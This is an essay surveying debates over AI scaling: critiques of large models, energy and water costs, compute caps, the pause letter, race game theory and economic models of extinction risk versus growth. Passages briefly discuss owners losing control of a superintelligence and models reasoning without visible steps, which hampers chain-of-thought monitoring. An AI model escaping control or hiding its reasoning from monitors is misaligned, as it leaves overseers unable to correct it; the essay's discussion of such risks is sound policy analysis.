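Hooker shows that size alone doesn't determine performance. Developers can also improve a model by removing duplicates and poor text from its data, teaching it to follow instructions, or letting it look things up. Much of a large model's extra capacity goes to learning rare facts and patterns, which Hooker considers inefficient. Companies still choose scale because it is the least risky way to improve a model. Training a bigger model fits into a quarterly plan, while a search for a better method may produce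 nothing. This helps explain how scaling can become the default even for managers who know other approaches might be cheaper.

There is also good evidence that many practical tasks don't need large models. In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) describe a study in which logistic regression, a simple statistical method, predicted seizure outcomes in epilepsy as well as deep learning did. For data in tables, such as company records, methods based on decision trees are usually faster and more accurate than neural networks. Another of their examples is a robot that serves dishes using a vision network of only 11 million parameters. These examples don't show that small models can write software or prove theorems. The authors accept that scale is sometimes useful, but argue that researchers give it too much attention.

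They also warn that test questions leak into training data and that models exploit shortcuts in tests. They raise these problems to question the claims made for large models, but the problems also weaken Hooker's leaderboard evidence.

Hooker's later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, and that results on actual tasks are "murky or inconsistent" (quoted in Dubach, 2026, *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*). Hooker also argues that future gains will come more from compute used while a model is running, better synthetic data and better interfaces. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue that the claim that error falls predictably as compute grows is testable, but the claim that new abilities will emerge along the way is not, because its supporters don't specify which abilities or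 when. That is a fair objection to using the second claim in a budget request, but it also means that critics can't refute the claim by pointing to one disappointing model.

Hooker has a commercial interest in the question, though companies that sell large models have far more money at stake on the other side. Fortune (2026) reports that her company, Adaption Labs, raised $50 million and is working on AI that learns without the usual heavy training. In a talk, *Adaption Labs — Gradient-Free Continual Learning* (2026), she argued that competitive smaller models would let more people take part in AI research.

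### Energy, money and control

Varoquaux and colleagues collect figures on the spending, energy use and carbon emissions of large AI models. Running ChatGPT cost OpenAI about $700,000 a day in 2023, and the company expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024. Training a large language model could emit up to 550 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and they calculate that within weeks of a popular chatbot's release, answering users takes more energy than training did. In 2024, Microsoft and Google said they would miss their climate targets because of AI's demand for energy.

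*Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025) reports that Google's data centers used 28 billion liters of water in 2023, up from 16 billion in 2021. Google's emissions rose nearly 50 percent from 2019 to 2023, Microsoft's rose 29 percent from 2020 to 2023, and Meta's rose 66 percent from 2021 to 2023. These are company-wide totals, and much of the growth came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so AI models can explain only part of it.

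One of the energy forecasts was too high. Varoquaux and colleagues cite a 2024 projection by the International Energy Agency that data centers and AI would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, more than Japan. In April 2025 the agency estimated that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and would use about 945 in 2030. The later figures exclude cryptocurrency, which the earlier one included, but that explains only part of the difference. Even under the lower forecast, consumption more than doubles in six years.

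Bhardwaj and colleagues also try to explain why growth should stop, using a model from *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on population and natural resources. In their version, investment produces better AI, which attracts more investment, until the process runs into something it can't expand. They name six barriers: diminishing returns, a shortage of new training data, doubtful profits, a shortage of energy, pressure to account for environmental damage, and organized public resistance. For diminishing returns, they cite an estimate that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that worked from about 65 to 75 percent. On the same trend, a trillion-dollar model would reach only about 91 percent.

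That calculation assumes that methods stay the same. The energy barrier has also been easier to push back than it looked. Bhardwaj and colleagues put the power needed for the 16,000 chips that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 at about 27 megawatts. By September 2026, the largest AI data center had an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers alone, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*. This doesn't refute Bhardwaj and colleagues, who expected companies to find temporary ways around the limits. But they don't give dates for those limits, so their theory is of little use for forecasting the next few years.

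Their list also combines reasons to expect growth to slow with reasons to want it to slow. A company has to stop building if it can't get electricity, but if it pollutes other people's air, it can keep building unless the neighbors or the government make it stop.

Varoquaux and colleagues argue that the pursuit of scale concentrates control of AI in a few companies. They report that three large cloud companies supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023. In early funding rounds, startups could pay up to 80 or 90 percent of what they raised to cloud providers, so a large share of the investment returned to the same few firms. University researchers can't afford the largest experiments, yet reviewers ask for them. The companies that can afford them benefit when researchers treat scale as the measure of good research, so they have a reason to promote that view.

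The AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, made a similar case in *Computational Power and AI* (2023). Large-scale AI depends on chips and cloud services from a few companies, which can influence who builds AI and on what terms. The institute treats this concentration as a problem for competition law and has favored separating cloud businesses from AI development.

The usual reply is that prices are falling rapidly, as Gundlach and colleagues measured, so a university can soon afford what only a large company could buy before. Falling prices spread access to older abilities, but the owners of the largest clusters still have the most advanced systems and decide what to build next.

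Greater efficiency may not reduce the environmental impact either. Varoquaux and colleagues point out that AlexNet did with a few graphics chips what had previously taken thousands of ordinary processors. Researchers responded by using many more graphics chips. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) raises the possibility of a similar response to DeepSeek, the Chinese company that found ways to build strong models with less powerful chips. Axios' *The AI boom tests the limits of growth* (2026) reports that companies aim to reduce the environmental impact of each unit of growth, and that Google increasingly emphasizes AI's environmental benefits. But if the impact per calculation falls by 20 percent while the number of calculations grows 2.5-fold, the total impact doubles.

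These critics ask for different things. Varoquaux and colleagues want researchers to report how much compute they use, compare large models with simpler ones, and value work on small systems. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) concludes from their work that scaling should be neither pursued by default nor opposed in every case. *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence* (2025) goes much further and argues that anyone who deploys such resource-hungry systems needs "an extremely well argued case". It bases this partly on the assertion that people use language models largely for misinformation, surveillance and creating desires, which overlooks much ordinary work. The argument for requiring a justification is stronger when it rests on the burdens these systems place on other people.

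### What the gains since 2025 answer

Large AI systems have improved greatly since most of these critics wrote. Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-2 test shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

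More training compute probably explains only part of the improvement. At fivefold growth a year, training runs would have become about 11 times larger in those 18 months, which by Kaplan and colleagues' formula would reduce a model's loss by about 11 percent. But a modest improvement in a model can produce a large jump in its test scores. If a puzzle takes 50 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will solve it less than 1 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will solve it about 60 percent of the time. Pre-training evidently still matters too. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models' ability to reason without writing down the steps closely tracks improvements in pre-training.

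Other gains required no further training. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Running a model for longer also helps. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Training compute, compute at the time of use and better methods all seem to have contributed to the gains, but these results don't measure how much each contributed.

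The gains are strong evidence against the prediction that AI would soon stop improving. They fit Hooker's view that progress would come increasingly from better methods and from compute used after training, but a model that works on a problem for 60 hours also needs chips. If scaling is dying slowly, that is true only of ever larger training runs, and companies can keep buying more computing power for other uses.

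A high score on a grid puzzle doesn't answer the other criticisms. Each puzzle has one right answer, so the score doesn't show whose values a model serves when people disagree. It also doesn't give a hospital a reason to replace a simple statistical method that already works. Better AI may make the critics' case about cost more urgent, because people will use more of it. The Wire, an Indian news site, argues that if the technology improves fast enough to reward its investors, cheaper computing may also increase the ecological damage.

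## Proposals to slow AI and the record of technologies held back, 2022–2025

People who feared that AI might kill everyone had a stronger reason to want less of it than the critics of large models did, yet until late 2022 few of them proposed slowing it down. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, found this strange. Her colleagues in AI safety had spent more than a decade on the very ambitious task of designing a superhuman machine that would be reliably good, but they dismissed slowing AI as too hard without giving it nearly as much thought.

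Grace used "slowing" to cover funders putting less money into AI, researchers moving from dangerous projects to safer ones, and labs halting one kind of system until someone showed it was safe. Less funding would slow the growth of compute directly, but the other two might leave it unchanged. She tentatively favored slowing AI, and was more confident that people should stop ruling it out.

Grace's main evidence was that societies often don't pursue valuable technologies. Her examples included nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concluded that the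 economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume.

The penicillin example doesn't apply well to computing. A profitable idea can go unused because nobody has recognized its value, but AI companies know what chips are worth to them and can't get as many as they want. The vaccine is a closer parallel, since people knew its value and a regulator held it back anyway.

Grace also argued that coordination doesn't always require a treaty. No treaty is needed to stop people from eating sand, because almost nobody wants to. If building a certain AI system would probably kill its builders, accurate information about that risk might be enough to stop them, provided they believed it.

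### The pause letter

Three months later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories within a week, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

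The letter put the burden of proof on developers, saying they should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. It also quoted OpenAI's statement that leading developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models, and said that point had come.

The letter's request was modest. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training run would grow by a factor of about 2.2 in the six months requested. The letter did not mention chip purchases.

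No leading lab paused. Musk founded xAI that same year, and its Grok 4 model later took about 25 times as much training compute as GPT-4. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2025 the institute published a statement that went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. About 134,000 people have signed it.

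This is good evidence that a voluntary appeal won't stop competing companies, but weak evidence about compulsory limits, because the letter had no penalties and no way to check compliance.

### A hard limit on computation

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, proposed a compulsory limit in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024). It would cap both the total number of operations used to train any single neural network and the number per second used to run it. He left the exact levels open but wanted to hold AI at roughly its abilities at the time. His example caps were 10²⁵ operations for training, about as many as GPT-4 took, and 10¹⁶ operations per second for running, roughly enough to process text at human speed. The training total would include the compute spent on preparing data and on any earlier networks used to make the model, so a company couldn't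 assemble one large model from several that each stayed just under the cap.

The United States would begin by asking companies to stop voluntarily, and would build the means of checking before anyone imposed a binding limit:

1. Companies register every training run above one hundredth of the limit with a government agency.
2. Chip makers add controls to their hardware. A cluster fast enough to reach the running limit has to ask a remote "custodian", such as the manufacturer, for regular permission to continue.
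3. The custodian reports how much computation its chips have done. The agency compares this with the register, so a large secret run would show up as a discrepancy.
4. Countries that make advanced chips sign a treaty creating a United Nations agency, which receives the same reports, sets the limit and can refuse permission to exceed it.

Aguirre thought this was practical because so few companies are involved. ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, and TSMC makes nearly all the chips. Ordinary computer owners would hardly notice, since a top gaming card would need about a thousand years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Manufacturers already control some products remotely, as Apple does when it locks a stolen phone.

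The main weakness of a cap, which Aguirre acknowledged, is that methods improve. He cited a finding that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If language models improved at that rate, after five years a developer could do with 10²⁵ operations what once took about 10²⁷. The agency would have to keep lowering the cap to stop AI systems from becoming more capable, and a lower cap would eventually affect universities and small firms.

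Delay has also made the proposal more demanding. In early 2024, a cap of 10²⁵ would have stopped companies from going much beyond their best models. By the end of 2025, it would have barred them from training models as large as those they were already selling.

The cap also wouldn't limit the total amount of computing. A company could build a hundred data centers and run permitted models in all of them, and Aguirre expected firms to put their resources into making these models better and more varied. The plan addresses the fear of uncontrollable AI but does little to limit the use of electricity or water.

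### Are abandoned technologies easy to miss?

AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas looked for historical precedents for holding back a technology in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the law website Verfassungsblog. Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they had started or considered. The United States abandoned several designs for missile defenses in space. English investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas has since collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need more research.

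He argued that people underestimate how common restraint is because the weapons governments decided not to build are much less well known than weapons like the atomic bomb. Historians who do find an abandoned project may assume that it could never have worked, even if officials dropped it because of a treaty or public pressure.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count a technology as held back when people dropped it because it was bad. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought gasoline cars more masculine and wanted to go touring, but gasoline also stored far more energy than the batteries of the time. We also can't calculate how often technologies are held back, because nobody has a list of all the ones that could have been. Individual cases are more informative if we know how much people wanted the technology and what they used instead.

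Proposals to slow AI often cite human cloning as a precedent, as the pause letter does. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. President Clinton quickly barred federal funding for cloning people, and many countries banned human cloning. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. But few people wanted one, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts and couples who have trouble conceiving can use in-vitro fertilization. Companies did clone cattle, horses and pets, for which there were paying customers.

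Editing the genes of human embryos is a harder case for people who believe technological progress is inevitable. The changes pass to later generations, so a country might hope to gain healthier or more capable citizens. Yet after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, a Chinese court sent him to prison. Grace notes that countries held back without an explicit agreement, although editing could have made them more competitive.

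But that advantage would have been slow and uncertain. An edited child takes twenty years to grow up, and scientists don't know how to improve a trait like intelligence, which depends on thousands of genes. Many couples who carry a genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by screening their embryos. The restraint is also recent, since a practical editing tool has existed only since 2012. By 2025, American startups were raising money to study embryo editing.

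The supersonic airliner is the best of these cases for testing the race argument, because rivals did go ahead. In 1963 President Kennedy backed an American design partly because Britain and France were building Concorde. Congress stopped funding it in 1971, and in 1973 the government banned civil supersonic flight over land, a ban Trump ordered repealed in 2025. Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only two airlines bought it, both state-owned at the time. The Soviet version carried passengers for less than a year. Boeing did much better with the 747, which was slower but far cheaper per seat, so the United States was probably better off for having lost the race.

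Nuclear power had a much larger market. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s and did not resume for about thirty years. Opponents and regulators played a part, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, but construction costs were also rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. Utilities could also burn coal or gas instead. France had little of either and built more than fifty reactors. Part of the American restraint ended when a customer wanted the electricity. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for its data centers from a reactor at Three Mile Island that was to be restarted.

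These cases show that delays can last decades, much longer than the year or two that pessimists about slowing AI often expect. They don't show that people readily give up something profitable that has no good substitute, a point that later defenders of inevitability emphasize. Maas himself warned that AI lacks features that helped in earlier cases, such as a long development period with nothing to sell. But a large computing cluster is much easier to find than a laboratory editing embryos.

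### When is it a race?

According to the race argument, one actor's restraint is pointless because rivals will go ahead. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organization, published a stark version in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. This applies Dafoe's theory of competition to a single decision.

Grace tested the argument with a simple game. Each of two players can build a powerful AI or wait. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is some risk of a catastrophe in which both players lose 10 units instead. Her rules give these average payoffs for one player:

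| Player's choice | Rival's choice | 10% risk | 50% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Wait | 7 | −1 | −10 |
| Wait | Build | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Build | Build | −2 | −6 | −10.5 |

At a 10 percent risk, each player does better by building, whatever the rival does. Building yields 7 rather than 0 if the rival waits, and −2 rather than −10 if the rival builds. Both players therefore build and end up with −2, although they would have had 0 if both had waited. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and the race argument applies.

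At a risk of 50 percent, each player's best choice is to do what the rival does. This is a *coordination game*, in which both players are content to wait as long as each trusts the other to wait. At 95 percent, waiting is better whatever the rival does. With these payoffs, the game changes at risks of 45 and 90 percent.

Grace stressed that the payoffs are made up, and the result depends heavily on the one assigned to catastrophe. If a catastrophe is counted as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the game becomes a coordination game at a risk of about 8 percent. The typical machine-learning researcher in a survey Grace cites put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10 percent. So two people who agree on the risk could disagree about whether this is a prisoner's dilemma, because one thinks extinction is ten times as bad as losing to a rival and the other thinks the two are about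 equally bad.

The size of the loss from a catastrophe also determines how much a player must trust the rival to wait. If the risk is 50 percent and the loss is 10 units, a player should wait only when at least 80 percent sure that the rival will. If the loss is 100 units, being 8 percent sure is enough.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion about governments. They accept the usual reasons for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. But they argue that these assumptions make a race terrible even for the leader. A rival facing permanent defeat might attack the leader's data centers before the system was ready. If the owners lost control of a machine powerful enough to defeat armies, the result would be a disaster. Even if they kept control, a handful of people could use it to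 take over their own country.

They give an example in which racing is still rational. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. A government that cares only about its own survival will build its system. By the same reasoning, it should wait if inspections can bring the chance of China building one below 10 percent.

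Inspection is therefore crucial, and experts disagree about whether it would work. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but think a superintelligence project would stand out because it needs enormous data centers. But companies also use enormous data centers to serve customers, and satellite photographs can't show which models the chips are running. Aguirre's reporting chips could help, if governments allowed them into their most sensitive buildings.

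In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress could be safer because it shortens the period when each country is guessing what the other has. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the problem, because companies in a hurry already neglect safety. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open enough for rivals to learn from it, but they have good reasons to keep secrets.

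Grace also built a more complicated model, in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work benefits the other. In one example, an unsafe system had only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival put everything into speed. The best strategy was still to work entirely on safety, because making the likely winner's system safer was worth more than a chance of winning. This result depends heavily on the rival using the research. Grace didn't think the model was very good, but it does show that "we must race" doesn't follow from "they are racing".

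### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has argued for years that talk of a race is itself dangerous. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2017) examined the risks of such rhetoric and suggested describing AI development in ways that would encourage cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh later called the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", according to a Transformer article that draws on a paper he co-wrote.

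The article points out that China's main plan for AI is mostly about spreading it through the economy and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Beijing also has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. Meanwhile, American companies have cited the threat of China when asking for contracts, fewer regulations and faster construction of data centers. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

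The companies' motives don't make the argument wrong. The evidence about Chinese policy is more important, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But American talk of global dominance might change China's plans, and the forecast of a race could then help to cause one.

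According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies. If so, one legislature could bind those companies, and none of them would have to trust the others.

### Could a pause make things worse?

An *overhang* is unused capacity that builds up during a pause and makes later progress more abrupt. Suppose governments forbid anyone to train a model larger than today's largest, and lift the ban after three years. Without it, training compute would have grown fivefold a year, or 125-fold in total. How far it jumps afterward depends on what happened to the supply of chips:

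| During the three-year ban | Possible jump when it ends |
|---|---|
| Companies keep adding chips at the usual pace | 125× |
| Spending stays flat, but chips improve 1.49-fold a year | 3.3× |
| Nobody adds or replaces chips | 1× |

Better methods would add to the effect. If they cut the compute needed for a given result 2.5-fold a year, each figure would effectively be about 16 times larger.

In the first case, people would have a few months, rather than three years, to get used to the same change, and researchers would have had no intermediate systems to study. Even so, the largest run would be no larger than it would have been without the ban, and the change would come no sooner.

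The objection fails if the authorities also limit chips, or if they raise the cap in steps. A cap that rose fivefold each year would restart the old trend three years late. The objection is also weaker if companies buy fewer chips when they have no better models to sell, which is plausible because their spending has followed their revenue. Engineers who have never managed a much larger training run may also need time to learn how.

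So an overhang is a minor problem for a six-month pause, where it amounts to a factor of only about two, but a serious one for a long cap like Aguirre's, which leaves companies free to buy chips. If such a cap collapsed after ten years because a major country withdrew, developers would already have a great deal of hardware to use.

Grace considered a related argument that if developers can delay only for a limited time, perhaps they should save the delay until AI is more advanced, when safety researchers can work on systems closer to the dangerous ones. She thought this might well be right but didn't claim to have settled it. Anyone who plans to slow down later, though, has to be able to recognize the right moment and still be able to stop when it comes.

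### Grace's essay in hindsight

Later writers have largely shared Grace's doubts about the arms-race model and, like Katzke and Futerman, worked out when it fails. Rendall and colleagues cite her follow-up article in *Time* in arguing that the winner of a race could lose control of what it built.

One prominent skeptic, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, also changed position. Grace quotes his 2022 argument that restraint by the leading developers would only buy time, because suitable chips were everywhere and several others would catch up within about two years. In 2023 he called in *Time* for a worldwide moratorium, enforced if necessary by bombing data centers that broke it. The two positions are compatible, since he had always said that only a worldwide halt would be enough, but he was now campaigning for a halt he had treated as out of reach.

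Events have not supported Grace's most testable guess, that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI labs of the danger would probably produce a decent slowdown. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but their companies kept increasing their use of compute. Perhaps the leaders were less worried than the statement suggested, or perhaps each believed that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful.

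## Weighing the benefits of more computing against its costs, 2023–2026

Whether to slow AI down depends partly on what people would lose by waiting. Since 2023, a few economists and philosophers have tried to estimate that loss and the dangers of going ahead. Others have asked whether data centers will ever earn back the money invested in them.

A complete justification for more computing power would compare the world with the added computing to the world without it. The comparison would include what users gain, what else the chips, workers and electricity could have produced, any harm to outsiders, and the chance of a disaster.

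Anyone justifying more computing power would also have to specify whether they are defending the total amount, the next unit or the speed of building. Suppose three data centers cost $10 billion each, and the first would do work worth $30 billion, the second $15 billion and the third $8 billion. Building all three is better than building none, since they produce $53 billion of value for $30 billion. But the third loses $2 billion, so an argument for the total may not support the next unit. The speed of building needs its own argument too. If the second center would cost only $7 billion next year, its owner should wait unless a year of use is worth more than the $3 billion saved.

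### How much danger is extra wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, society chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. All the growth and danger arrive at once, and the survivors keep their new standard of living forever. Jones deliberately chose a growth rate generous to AI, since the US economy has grown about 2 percent a year. He says he made up the 1 percent risk.

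To compare the two, he uses an estimate that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. One more year of AI therefore gains 10 percent of a year's consumption and costs 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent, so it is worth having. But as people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when

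δ × v = g

where δ is the yearly risk, v is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, and g is the growth rate. With Jones's figures, that happens when v reaches 10.

How soon it gets there depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Jones's results differ enormously:

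| γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Two people who agree completely about what AI can do and how dangerous it is could still disagree about whether to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. The best choice also depends heavily on the size of the risk. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the first year of AI loses the equivalent of 12 percent of a year's consumption and gains only 10 percent, so never starting is best for all three values of γ.

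When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would raise well-being only from today's 6 to 7 on the scale Jones uses. In his second model, AI brings a single risk of extinction at the start, and the economy would grow 2 percent a year without AI. People should accept a risk of up to about 5 percent for growth of 10 percent a year, and only about 7 percent for infinite consumption.

Longer lives would raise the acceptable risk of extinction much more. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk in the 10 percent growth case would rise from about 5 percent to 29 percent, because extra years of life don't lose value in the model the way extra consumption does. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse than separate deaths at the same individual risk, and would accept less risk of it.

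His model compares only using AI with not using it, and leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make it safer. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) added that option. In August 2025, correcting an error in the original code revealed that pausing was best for some of the parameter values tried.

The model also doesn't include chips. To apply it to computing power, someone would have to estimate how much growth and how much danger another data center adds. A center that runs existing AI models for hospitals might add growth with little danger, while one that trains a much more powerful AI model might add a lot of both.

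### Waiting to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) studied how quickly an economy should adopt a technology whose dangers are still unknown. In their model, each of many industries can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the harm is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some of the industries that adopted it can't switch back. They give the example of schools that might be unable to get rid of language models even after learning that the models harm students.

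Each year without a disaster is some evidence that none is coming. Suppose people initially see a 50 percent chance that the technology is the disastrous kind and think that, if it is, disaster strikes at a rate of 10 percent a year. They should lower their estimate to 27 percent after 10 quiet years, 12 percent after 20, and 5 percent after 30. The best approach is therefore to adopt the technology first in the industries where it could do the least harm and expand as confidence grows.

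Their most surprising result is that faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption. One reason is that the possible harm grows with the technology's abilities. Another is that most of the benefits of a very fast-improving technology lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them. The result holds only if the harms are so large that people would want to abandon the technology after a disaster. It also may not hold in the early years, because faster improvement makes the new technology overtake the old one sooner.

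Unlike Jones's cautious cases, Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for waiting doesn't depend on γ. They assume that an extra dollar is always worth the same, and waiting is still worthwhile because some mistakes are permanent.

The weakest assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how few industries adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can notice many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. But if people mostly discover harms by using the technology, slowing adoption also slows learning, and small early trials become more valuable. Caution can do harm in other ways. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), who has also studied how fast society should adopt AI, cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability law.

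In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the harm it causes. For instance, a social media company could profit from disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy. The best remedy would be a tax set separately for each industry. If that is impossible, a government can ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until it is more confident that the technology is safe. A limit on chips would be much cruder, because the same chips can run a hospital's software and a disinformation campaign.

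### The people who die while others wait

Bostrom's completion conjecture gave no dates, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he asks when to build superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and aging. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

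His simplest calculation gives the average living person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on curing aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 percent.

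The 97 percent figure compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety improves, and far lower risks can then justify a delay. In his model, everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, so another year of safety work is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 2.5 percent of its current value. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, a year's work has to bring it below about 18 percent. For most combinations of risk and safety progress, the best delay is under ten years.

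That simplification makes short delays look more harmful than they are. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population, not 2.5 percent. Most living people are young enough to survive a few years' wait. At the actual death rate, a year's work would only have to reduce the risk from 20 percent to about 19.4 percent to justify the delay.

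In many of Bostrom's more detailed scenarios, the best course is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers would learn much faster from the real system than from its predecessors. On that view, society might build computing power quickly but restrict its use at the most dangerous moment. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

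*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are alive now. In earlier work, Bostrom found that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. In a note with the paper's online version, he said that other important factors had to be considered before deciding which timing was best overall. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless read the paper as an argument for rushing, a position he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

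Giving the future more weight can justify taking more risk as well as less. In Jones's model, it pushes the acceptable risk toward zero if AI only makes people richer, but above 90 percent if AI brings unlimited wealth and also halves the death rate, because future people would live longer too.

People alive today would also disagree with each other about when to launch. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, while healthy young people lose less by waiting. A company that chooses the date for everyone is therefore putting some people's interests ahead of others'.

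### What GDP and revenue measure

These models don't include the price of a data center. The best-known recent figures for that price come from the economist Jason Furman and the research firm Gartner.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much the construction boom has raised US GDP. Companies were spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centers and the equipment inside them. About half of that was above the earlier trend, but the extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent because three-quarters of it went to imports. When an American company imports a $1 million server, investment rises by $1 million and net exports fall by the same amount, so GDP doesn't change. The rise in AI shares also made shareholders richer and more willing to spend, which brought the total effect to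 about 0.6 percent.

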